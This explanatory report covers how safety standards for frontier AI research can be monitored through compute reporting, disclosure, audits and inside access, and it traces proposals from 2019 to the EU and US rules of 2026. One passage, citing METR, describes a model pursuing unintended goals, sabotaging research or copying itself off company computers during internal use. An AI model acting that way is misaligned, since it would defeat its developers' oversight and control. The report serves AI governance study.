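# Monitoring Safety Standards in Advanced AI Research: Computing Power, Disclosure and Inside Access

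## Background: safety standards and the stages of AI research

A safety standard for artificial intelligence specifies what a developer must test, protect or document before taking a given step. Other industries have long had such rules, mostly for products on sale. For example, regulators limit contaminants in food, and an aircraft must pass certain tests before it carries passengers. Standards for AI research cover work done inside a company before there is anything to sell, and this work is harder to inspect. Monitoring these standards means checking whether companies follow them.

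Frontier developers, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, train AI models at or near the most capable level of the time. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, divides the task of governing these companies into standards, incentives to follow them, and evidence that developers do. Evidence is easy to get when the rule is about a product. An inspector can buy a toy and measure the parts a child might choke on. A process standard is a rule about how people do the work, so an inspector can't check it by examining a product. Some process standards are also enforced standards, which a firm gains by ignoring, perhaps because the test it skips would take a month. Firms follow these only if someone checks and penalises violations.

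### The terms, applied to one rule

One example of a safety standard is a rule that a developer must test a new model for dangerous abilities before its own staff start to use the model widely. Such abilities might include helping someone build a biological weapon or doing AI research without people. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes a version of this rule.

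That sentence is still too vague to be a standard. Brundage asks for enough detail that a company can act on a standard and others can agree to it. The sentence leaves nearly everything open, including which abilities count, whether testers get the version with safeguards or the one without, and whether wide use means fifty engineers or five hundred. Some developers answer such questions in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a danger level.

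Monitoring means continually checking whether the company follows the rule. Someone has to learn of each model the company starts using internally, soon enough to ask for the test results. The checks and the people entitled to make them form a monitoring regime.

Verification is narrower. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define it as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Suppose a company states that it finished testing on 3 March and gave staff access to the model on 5 March. Time-stamped test logs and access records could provide evidence beyond the company's own word. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that the check must not expose the developer's secrets or weaken the system's security, which makes verification much harder.

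In an audit, a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to check whether its statements are accurate or whether it meets a standard. A third-party audit is one carried out by an auditor from outside the organisation. An auditor of the testing rule might list every model that staff used in a year and look for any that bypassed the tests. The auditor might also find that the company followed the rule but used tests too weak to catch anything. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge practices as well as claims, because a company that claims only to have "thought about safety" will pass any check of its honesty.

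Disclosure is information that a developer gives to the public or to a government, whether voluntarily or because it is required to. If the company publishes its two dates in March, it has disclosed them, but nobody has yet verified them. An auditor can also verify the dates while the logs stay confidential.

### How a frontier model comes to exist

An AI model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and training is the process that sets them. Training runs on specialised chips in data centres. The computing power of these chips is called compute, and the size of a training run is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

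Researchers first train small models to find out which changes of method or data are worth trying at full size, and they generate artificial training data. Some of the models they train are never developed further. This exploratory work accounts for most spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went on the final training runs for released models. The shares were 22.6% and 12.3% for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their finances when they listed in Hong Kong.

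These are rough numbers. For the Chinese companies Denain and Wu had to turn operations into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. They assumed 15 to 35% for most training, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. With the chip they assumed, the formula gives a cost of between about $12 million and $56 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The shares also measure spending, and because experiments keep chips less busy than a final run does, the final run's share of the actual arithmetic is probably somewhat higher than its share of spending. Even with generous allowance for these uncertainties, anyone who watches only the final run misses a large part of the research. That matters for compute thresholds, the amounts of training compute above which legal duties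 begin, because people who discuss them often have only the final run in mind.

The large training run, or pretraining, comes next. Anthropic pretrained its model Claude Mythos Preview on public internet text, private datasets and material generated by other models. Developers save snapshots of the model as training proceeds. Further training, usually called post-training, then turns the raw model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's International AI Safety Report, says that gains in ability come increasingly from post-training. Several versions of a model can exist at this stage, including a "helpful only" one with no safeguards.

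Developers often start using an AI system internally before the public has seen it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define this internal use as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, where it does real work. The internal version may have fewer restrictions than the public one, and it may have permissions that no customer gets, such as changing experimental code or launching training runs. Anthropic's chief executive has said that AI wrote roughly 90% of the company's internal code.

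Claude Mythos Preview is a real case close to the testing rule. According to Anthropic, early signs in training suggested a very capable model, so the company held a 24-hour review before wide internal use to gain assurance that it would not damage internal systems. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. The company published its system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, on 7 April, and gave access to a small number of partners without a general release. Anthropic had never held such a review before, which implies that earlier models reached staff without one. Outsiders rely on the company's own account for what they know about the review.

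Release, if it happens, is the last stage, but the stages can overlap. For example, employees may use an early snapshot of a model while their colleagues are still training later ones.

### What outsiders can see

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that satellite images show the chillers that keep chips from overheating, and that these images can be combined with building permits and hardware specifications to estimate a site's capacity. It is harder to tell who is using a site and for what. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a site in Nebraska has 237 megawatts of power for computing equipment and the equivalent of 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but it marks the listed user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Confirming the user would still not show what the site is used for, because developers may experiment, train models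 and serve customers from the same buildings, as Epoch AI notes of the sites it tracks.

Estimates for whole companies have the same weakness. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and other uses. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have directly disclosed its capacity over time. Reported figures suggest that it split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, but they do not show what the research was.

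Published documents fill part of the gap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that drop may come from new questions and newly scored companies. Training data and training compute were among the subjects on which companies were most secretive. Companies that rank well can still disclose little about their research. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* places AI21 and Anthropic at the top for 2025 among the six companies scored in every edition. Yet *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the size, architecture, training data and methods of two new Anthropic models as undisclosed.

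Internal use is even harder for outsiders to see. A public product brings user reports, outside researchers' tests and press coverage, whether or not the developer wants them. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces no such signals, so information gets out only when the company releases it. The table summarizes the situation at each stage.

| Stage | What an outsider can observe | What stays hidden |
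|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | Chip purchases and data-centre power, for all of a company's work together; papers it chooses to publish | Methods on trial, failed runs, models that researchers trained and dropped |
| Large training run | Construction, cooling and power capacity at big sites | Whether the chips are training, experimenting or serving users; the size of the run; the data |
| Further training | Very little at the time; an outline later, if the developer publishes one | Methods, behaviour of earlier snapshots, versions without safeguards |
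| Internal use | Executives' remarks; later reports | Which models staff use and with what permissions; test results; safety work that the company skipped |
| Release | The product, its system card, users' complaints, independent tests | How the developer made it; results it left out; stronger models it kept back |

### Why product tests cannot stand in

Testing models only just before release is the simplest approach, but it comes too late to prevent harm that happens earlier. METR describes three ways this could happen. Thieves might copy the weights of an unreleased model. An employee might misuse a powerful model for private ends. Or the model itself might pursue unintended goals during training or internal use, and sabotage research or copy itself off the company's computers. Training is also hard to undo, because even after a company withdraws a model from its staff, someone could steal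 the weights as long as they exist. METR still thinks testing before release is probably necessary, but says developers and evaluators have relied on it too heavily.

Some models never reach product testing. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company may use a model internally before releasing it, or for the model's whole life. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and some participants saw pressures toward release, including the money to be made from selling the models and a culture of boasting. But one participant described a middle course, in which a company could train a strong model, keep it, and sell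 cheaper models that learned from it. Testers would then examine the cheaper models and learn little about the strong one.

Even a released model is poor evidence of how its developer made it. An outside tester could not tell whether the developer had followed the testing rule, because a model tested before staff touched it would give the same answers as an identical model that was not. A safe product therefore does not show that the work was careful, although a dangerous one can be a sign that something went wrong earlier. Brundage and colleagues call the general mistake an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company. For example, a company may tightly control its flagship product but not an internal research model with wider permissions. The evidence that would settle how the work was done is in the company's own files: the history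 of snapshots, test logs, approval emails, and records of what each block of compute was for.

Outsiders can learn about the research itself from three sources. Compute records, such as power use, chip sales and logs of what the chips ran, can indicate that a large training run took place and roughly how big it was. Disclosure gives the public or a government the developer's own account of its models, tests and decisions. Inside access lets auditors on a visit, or embedded evaluators with access close to an employee's, read the files and question the staff. Employees who report what they have seen provide a less orderly form of inside access.

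## 2019 to 2022: the first proposals to monitor safety standards for research

Peter Cihon, then a research affiliate at the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed an early plan for monitoring AI research. In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) argued that two existing international standards bodies could help make AI development safer: a joint committee of ISO and the IEC, which write technical standards for industries worldwide, and the IEEE, an engineers' professional association. Both had begun work on AI, but ISO and the IEC focused mostly on making markets run more smoothly, and the IEEE mostly on ethics. Cihon wanted standards to cover research as well.

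### Why such a standard would not arise by itself

Cihon sorts standards by whether they cover a product or a management process, and by whether firms have their own reasons to follow them. Phone makers, for example, want a shared protocol because a phone that can call every other phone is worth more than one that can call only its own model. They need no inspector to make them follow it. Cihon calls this a network standard. His other kind is the enforced standard, such as a pollution rule that protects people other than the polluter. The examples in the table are Cihon's.

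| | Product | Process |
|---|---|---|
| **Network** | Wi-Fi protocols; the dimensions of shipping containers | ISO 9001 for quality management; ISO/IEC 27001 for information security |
| **Enforced** | Forest Stewardship Council labels on paper; the EU's CE safety marking | ISO 14001 for environmental management; ISO 26262 for the safety of vehicle electronics |

In game theory, a network standard is a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what the others do. An enforced standard is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. All AI developers might be better off if everyone tested carefully, but each gains by skipping the tests, whatever the others do.

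A safety rule for AI research is an enforced process standard, and Cihon expected it to be especially hard to establish because research is so far from any sale. A carmaker can refuse to buy parts from a supplier without a certificate, but nobody buys an experiment, so no customer can insist that it was safe. Trade law doesn't help much either, because the World Trade Organization agreement that pushes governments to adopt international standards covers only products and the processes tied to them. Cihon concluded that a safety standard for basic research was unlikely without a concerted effort by AI researchers, few of whom were involved at the time. Of the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft sat on the US committee that feeds into the ISO work, and none sat on the British one.

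The idea of monitoring research first appears in a footnote. Cihon lists the usual ways to check compliance: periodic audits, applications to renew a certificate, and investigations after a failure or a tip from an employee. In the footnote, he adds that standards for the safety of advanced research "will benefit from novel monitoring regimes". He doesn't explain there why the usual methods would fall short, but one possible reason is that an annual audit could discover only months after a laboratory had trained a model that it had skipped its precautions.

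### From a checklist to live monitoring

Later in the report, Cihon sketches how a research standard might develop. It would begin with a checklist that researchers complete before starting a project. They would write down precisely what the system should do (its specification), what they had done to keep it working under unexpected conditions (robustness), and how they would monitor and control it (assurance). Cihon also suggests building a checklist into research software that would prompt researchers about risks before they could train a model. This would take few resources, but researchers in a hurry could enter meaningless answers.

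A later version would have researchers certify that they follow a set of best practices, and would reserve monitoring for high-risk projects. Cihon proposes a separate standard to define high risk, perhaps with several categories like those engineers already use in functional safety, the discipline of reducing the danger from equipment failures to a tolerable level. Another standard would set out the practices and precautions required at each level of risk, and further standards would cover certification and monitoring.

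In the finished scheme, an outside body would certify laboratories and could verify their compliance, for example through "real-time monitoring of researchers' use of large amounts of computing hardware". Cihon gives no design for such monitoring, and engineers worked on the technical problem only later.

The definition of high risk is the weakest part of these proposals, because a laboratory has to classify a project before anyone knows what the resulting model will be able to do. Cihon proposes a standard way to measure the abilities of AI systems, which could help to rate how dangerous they are, but he concedes that it has to wait for more basic research. Even a good test would work only on a model that already exists. Planned computing power is one of the few things a laboratory knows in advance, so it is an attractive trigger for closer monitoring, even though it is only a rough guide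 to danger.

### What it takes to make cheating unprofitable

A certificate does little if a company can cheat and keep it. Economists usually analyse this problem by comparing what a firm saves by breaking a rule with what it can expect to lose. A firm that cares only about money complies if

probability of detection × penalty > saving from cheating

If skipping safety work saves a developer $20 million and inspectors have a 10% chance of noticing, the penalty must exceed $200 million to deter this, because 10% of $200 million is $20 million. If better monitoring raises the chance of detection to 50%, any penalty above $40 million is enough. But if the law caps the penalty at $15 million, the developer profits from cheating even when inspectors catch it every time.

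A fine is only one kind of penalty. If a developer with a 10% chance of being caught would also lose a certificate that brings in $50 million of business, the fine has to exceed only $150 million.

The calculation is crude. Managers may care about safety for its own sake or fear an accident more than a fine, and they can only guess at the chance of detection. The benefit of skipping a month of tests is also hard to express in money, since it may mainly be a month's lead over a rival. Still, the calculation shows why monitoring and penalties have to be designed together. A regime that misses most violations needs very large penalties to deter them, and even perfect monitoring will not deter violations if the penalty is trivial.

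### What ISO 14001 shows about voluntary standards

Cihon's main evidence that firms will accept a costly process standard is ISO 14001, which covers environmental management. To get a certificate, a company must review its environmental practices, make a plan to improve them, assign responsibility for it and correct problems. By 2017 there were more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, although the process could cost more than $100,000 per site. The standard had also spread to middling firms that did not market themselves as green. However, Cihon notes that ISO 14001 had not solved the larger environmental problems, and he does not expect AI standards to be a complete solution either.

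The number of certificates shows how many firms thought one worth paying for, but not whether those firms then behaved better. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash examined 3,709 US facilities subject to air pollution law, 151 of which had a certificate by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as breaking the rules. Because facilities that seek certificates may already differ from the rest, they first modelled which ones would get certified and then estimated the effect of certification, taking account of each facility's record in 1995 and 1996. They found that certification reduced the time a facility spent out of compliance by about 25 days a year.

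That is a respectable effect, but much of it seems to depend on the statistical adjustment. The averages Potoski and Prakash report are much closer. Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. They acknowledge the usual weaknesses of a study without random assignment, including that some facilities may have belonged to other voluntary programmes that account for part of the effect.

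Potoski and Prakash suspect that outside audits were part of the reason the standard worked. They suggest that the management system catches violations that come from ignorance, while the auditor discourages deliberate ones. The managers and regulators they interviewed repeatedly made the second point. They also contrast ISO 14001 with Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme that required a management system too but, according to earlier research, did not appear to reduce its members' pollution. However, the two programmes differ in many ways, and Potoski and Prakash had no direct evidence of why certification helped.

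Later reviews are less encouraging. In *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001*, Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues (2017) reviewed 94 papers, selected for relevance and rigour from 2,796 potentially relevant ones. They report that the findings contradict each other, that the field has no agreed measure of environmental performance, and that its methods are so alike that they tend to produce predictable and optimistic results. Some of the critical studies they cite found that many certified organisations never connected the standard to their daily work. In *ISO 14001, EMAS and environmental performance*, Erauskin-Tolosa, Zubeltzu-Jaka and colleagues (2020) still called the findings on voluntary environmental certificates "scattered and inconclusive".

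Even the favourable result would be hard to apply to AI research. The facilities in the 2005 study already faced binding law and government inspectors, and Potoski and Prakash explicitly don't claim that the standard would work if the law were weaker. Cihon was writing about research that no comparable law covered. The costs may also differ greatly, and a firm that spends $100,000 on a certificate to improve its reputation might not give up $20 million for the same reason. Potoski and Prakash could measure the effect of certification only because regulators kept a monthly record of violations at each facility. Nobody had such a record for AI laboratories, so a similar study of an AI research standard would have been impossible.

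### Were there really no precedents?

Cihon wrote that standards governing fundamental research are "without precedent". He knew of safety standards for laboratory processes in biology, but thought they did not apply directly to the process of cutting-edge research. Two older systems for overseeing laboratories are a useful test of his claim.

The first is Good Laboratory Practice. In the 1970s US regulators discovered faked and careless work in safety studies that companies used to get drugs and pesticides approved. The United States responded with rules for the laboratories, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted international principles in 1981. The principles require a laboratory to write a study plan before the experiment begins, keep the raw data, and have people outside the study check how it was done. Government inspectors visit the laboratory and can trace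 the figures in a final report back to the original records.

Good Laboratory Practice is a process standard with real monitoring, and it addresses a problem that AI research shares, which is that readers can't tell from a finished report whether the work behind it was honest. But it covers safety studies meant for regulators, not basic research. Companies also have a strong reason to comply, because a regulator can reject a study that breaks the rules, and the product may then never reach the market. Good Laboratory Practice would be a good template for the tests a developer runs on a finished AI model, but it doesn't refute Cihon's claim about fundamental research.

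The US rules for recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined from different sources, are a much stronger counterexample. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued them in 1976, after scientists had raised concerns about their own experiments. The rules sort experiments by risk and assign each class a level of physical containment. Researchers must get approval before starting many of the riskier experiments. A biosafety committee at each institution reviews the work, and at least two of its members must come from outside.

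The NIH rules govern fundamental research, and they contain most of Cihon's early steps: a review before work begins, a definition of risk, and precautions for each level of risk. So his claim is too strong if it is about research rules in general. It is more defensible if it is about international standards bodies, the subject of his report, since the NIH rules came from a national funding agency.

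The main penalty for breaking the NIH rules is the loss of NIH money. An institution that takes such money for recombinant DNA work must apply the rules to all of its work of that kind, including privately funded projects, but companies with no NIH funding follow them only if they choose to or if another law requires it. A funding agency likewise has little hold over frontier AI developers, which raise most of their money privately. The NIH system also relies heavily on each institution's own committee and lacks the continuous outside monitoring that Cihon imagined for large computing projects.

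### 2020: claims that outsiders can check

In the month that Cihon's report appeared, researchers met to discuss how AI developers could prove their claims about their own work. The resulting report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), was published a year later and had 59 authors from 30 institutions, including OpenAI, Google and several universities. It began by observing that dozens of AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders could rarely tell whether they followed them. One question it addressed was how a developer could know that its competitors weren't cutting corners. This question arises from the same prisoner's dilemma, in which a company would behave well if it could trust the others to do the same.

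Three of the report's ten recommendations bear directly on monitoring research. One was to set up a task force on third-party audits, whose auditors would get secure access to private information. The report left open who should pay for the audits and whether the auditors should be private firms or government bodies. Detailed proposals for audits of frontier developers came several years later.

Another recommendation was for standards bodies to develop requirements for audit trails, which are logs of how people designed, built, tested and ran a system. An airliner's flight recorder is one example. AI developers could already produce many such records, including changes to code and logs of training runs, but no standard specified which ones to keep. The recommendation covered only AI in safety-critical uses such as vehicles, so it would have excluded most of a laboratory's exploratory experiments,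 although the same kind of log would be useful there.

Brundage and colleagues came closest to Cihon's final step when they recommended that at least one AI laboratory account in great detail for the computing power used in a single project. If such accounts became reliable, an auditor could compare an organisation's total computing power with the amount it reported using, and a gap might reveal unreported work. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips for three months, but its records account for the use of only 6,000. The auditor can then ask about the other 4,000, though the gap alone proves nothing, because those chips may have been broken, idle or serving customers.

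Measurements of computing use can be compared only if everyone counts in the same way, and in 2020 they did not. Chips can calculate with numbers of different precision, and an operation on 8-bit numbers needs much less hardware than one on 64-bit numbers, so a simple count of operations can mislead. Projects often mix several types of chip. A project may also start from a model that someone trained earlier, and it is unclear whether to count the original training too. Because of these problems, Brundage and colleagues did not want to make comprehensive reporting compulsory for everyone. They were also unsure who should see the reports. However, more and more computing took place in very large data centres, so a small number of operators could introduce good accounting for much of the industry.

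The report acknowledged that a narrow claim, such as a score on a particular test, is easier to verify than the claim people care about, which is that a system is safe. Even when outsiders can verify a claim, they may not bother. If someone does show that a claim is false, the people it harms may have no power to make the company change. For this reason, the report argued that regulation would be necessary. Compared with Cihon's plan, it offered better tools for detection but no penalties, and it mostly recommended research and pilot projects, which developers were free to ignore.

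### 2021: governments as the monitors

The next proposal assigned monitoring to governments. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that officials kept being surprised by technologies, such as facial recognition and deepfakes, that had been in development for years. They distinguished measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is repeating the measurement over time to reveal changes. They wanted governments to do both, partly so that officials would develop the skills to understand AI and partly so that industry wouldn't be left to assess itself.

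Most of what Whittlestone and Clark proposed to measure was public. Governments could count papers in each field, follow results on standard tests, and estimate from published papers how much computing power a result had required. They could also test products on sale, as the US standards agency NIST did in 2019 when it evaluated more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark suggested starting with small pilot projects tied to a clear policy need, because they worried that a government might set up a measurement office whose findings never reached decision-makers.

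Their main idea for research that had not yet led to a product was an early warning system based on computing power. Studies of language models had found that performance improves fairly predictably as developers train with more computing power. A government that knew where large amounts were in use would therefore have some idea of who was about to build a very capable system.

It is hard to see how the government would get the information that the early warning system needed. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark say that they don't want governments to seek privileged access to company information, beyond what an ordinary customer could get, though they briefly allow that companies and governments might share confidential information about emerging security threats. An ordinary customer can't see how many chips a developer is using to train its next model. Published papers could supply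 estimates only while companies kept publishing the details, and by 2025 training compute was one of the subjects on which they were most secretive.

Some later proposals dropped this restriction. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, along with legal protection for employees who report problems. It argues that a developer could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

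### What the standards bodies produced

When Cihon surveyed the field in January 2019, he classed three of the IEEE's AI projects as enforced process standards. They covered data about children and students, employers' handling of data, and systems that nudge people's behaviour, but not the safety of research. The joint ISO and IEC committee was at an earlier stage, and its trustworthiness group was drafting technical reports on subjects such as bias and the robustness of neural networks. In 2024 *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* repeated Cihon's description of AI standards work as mostly about market efficiency and ethics, but it cites his 2019 report as the source, so it isn't independent evidence that nothing had changed.

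The committee's most important standard for this purpose is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation manages its AI work. Like ISO 14001, it requires an organisation to assess its risks, choose controls, check whether they work and try to improve. An outside body can audit the system and issue a certificate, so the standard provides the third-party certification in Cihon's plan.

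The standard provides little of the rest. It is for organisations of any size that provide or use AI products and services, and most of these organisations aren't involved in frontier research. It has no category for the most capable models and doesn't prescribe tests for dangerous abilities. One of its controls concerns documenting the computing resources behind an AI system, but no outside party monitors the chips.

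An audit under ISO/IEC 42001 could examine frontier research but is not required to, because the organisation decides which activities its management system covers and can leave out controls if it gives a justification. If a developer includes its research, an auditor can ask whether researchers assessed the risks and followed the company's procedures. If it includes only its commercial products, the auditor has no reason to look at an unreleased model. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate, more than a year before it first reviewed a model ahead of wide internal use, so a developer could earn the certificate without such a review.

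## 2023 and 2024: governments begin to count computing power

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to watch for large uses of computing power, but their proposal left officials to rely mostly on published papers. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the US Commerce Department to require companies to report their largest training runs. The European Union adopted a similar duty in 2024 as part of the AI Act, its main law on AI. Both rules use a threshold of computing power to determine what companies must report.

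### Why computing power came first

Developers make AI models from data, algorithms and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern, for four reasons. It is detectable, since training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to sell someone a chip, whereas nobody can reliably take back an algorithm that people have copied. It is quantifiable, so a law can set a numerical threshold. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a few companies dominating the design of AI chips, their manufacture and the machines that print the circuits.

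For monitoring, the most important properties of compute are that officials can detect it and count it. Excludability and the narrow supply chain help more with enforcement, because a government could in principle stop chip sales to a developer that refuses to report. Developers also plan their compute in advance, which fits Cihon's idea of identifying high-risk projects before they begin.

Sastry and colleagues write that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified". The company that runs the chips can measure and report it fairly easily, but outsiders have more trouble verifying it, as the wide range in Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind suggests.

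### Estimating the size of a training run

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a standard approximation for large language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights. Tokens are the pieces of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, compute the model's prediction, and the other four compute how to adjust the weights. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token, so for those the formula should include only the parameters in use.

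A dense model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and well below the 10²⁶ in the US order.

Someone who knows the hardware but not the model can estimate the same figure by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation. For example, 16,000 chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, running at 40% utilisation, would take about 66 days to perform 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If a company's two estimates differ widely, an inspector can ask why.

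The European Commission accepts either method and allows an error of 30%. A developer could therefore estimate in good faith that a run took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold, when it really took 1.04 × 10²⁵, above it. Under the guidelines, developers should count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. This crudely settles one of the measurement questions that Brundage and colleagues raised in 2020.

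### Executive Order 14110

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president demand information from industry. The order applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, presumably because a small specialised model could help someone make a biological weapon.

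A company developing such a model, or intending to, had to tell the government about its current and planned training, who held the weights, and how it protected both from attack. It also had to provide some evidence about safety by sharing the results of its red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something harmful.

The order separately required anyone with a large enough computing cluster to report its location and total computing power, whatever the cluster was used for. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data centre, with fast connections between the machines. That is about 100,000 of the chips in the example above, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days at 40% utilisation.

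The government did collect some reports. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, major developers and compute providers had already answered a mandatory survey by September 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed to make reporting routine. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, summarises the proposal. Companies would have had to notify the department each quarter if they were training a model or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds. Those with nothing to report would have had to affirm that, which is sensible because officials otherwise couldn't tell a company that did no large training from one that didn't report it.

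The proposal was still not final in November 2024. On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump rescinded the order, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

### The European duty to notify

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Such a model counts as posing "systemic risk", roughly the risk of harm large enough to affect the whole EU market or society. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will.

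Companies allocate chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's total training compute before the large training run starts. A notification can therefore arrive before the model exists. The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the estimation method. If the first estimate is below the threshold, the company must keep tracking the total and notify the Commission if it later crosses the threshold.

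The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce it for the first year. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that this changed on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million. If breaking a rule saved that company €20 million and it expected the maximum fine, a 7% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. Detection is more likely to be the weak point than the size of the fine, because the company writes the notification itself.

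### What is in force in December 2026

The EU duty is in force, and the Commission can enforce it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, confirms both dates. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the changes mainly as later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions on sexual imagery and simpler paperwork for smaller firms. The threshold still appears to be 10²⁵.

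The United States has nothing comparable at the federal level. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026. The order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine certain models before other trusted partners get them. Participation is voluntary, and officials are to select the models based on their hacking ability, measured in classified tests, instead of their training compute. Some states have passed their own disclosure laws.

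The two systems never overlapped. Between January and August 2025, neither the federal government nor the EU required developers to report large training runs.

### Five hundred experiments

A developer that runs 500 experiments of 10²³ FLOP each uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, five times the EU threshold and more than the 400-billion-parameter model above. But each experiment uses only a hundredth of the threshold, so whether the developer has to report anything depends on how the law adds them up.

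The EU counts computing power separately for each model. The Commission's general rule is to include all computing power that contributed to a model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions.

| Computing spent on | Counts towards the EU total? |
|---|---|
| The large training run, and later training by the same company | Yes |
| Generating private artificial training data, including samples rejected from a batch that the developer uses | Yes |
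| Earlier training of weights that the developer builds into the model | Yes |
| Experiments that help only by teaching the researchers something | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Training another model whose answers this one learns from (distillation) | No |
| Training reward models, which score a model's answers during training | No |

If the 500 experiments only taught researchers how to train better, their computing power doesn't count toward any model's total. The US order had no rule for adding up experiments. It did require a company with a covered model to report "any ongoing or planned activities" related to developing it, which officials might have read to include experiments. The owner of a large enough cluster would also have had to report it, but only its location and computing power. A cluster just over the reporting threshold could finish all 500 experiments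 in about two weeks.

There are decent reasons to leave experiments out. A lesson from one experiment may improve ten later models, and any rule for dividing the experiment's compute among them would be arbitrary. Five hundred small models are also much less capable than one model trained with the same total compute, so they are mostly a distraction for anyone trying to find dangerous models. Leaving them out is a much bigger problem for anyone who wants to monitor research, since exploratory work accounts for most of the spending on research compute.

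The exception for distillation could matter more. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model it keeps for itself, then uses 6 × 10²⁴ to train a cheaper model on the first model's answers. The cheaper model's total includes the computing that generated those answers but none of the 5 × 10²⁵, so it stays below the threshold. One of the researchers interviewed about automated AI research had described this business plan. Whether the company must notify the Commission about the stronger model depends on how the Act treats internal use.

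### What cloud providers could add

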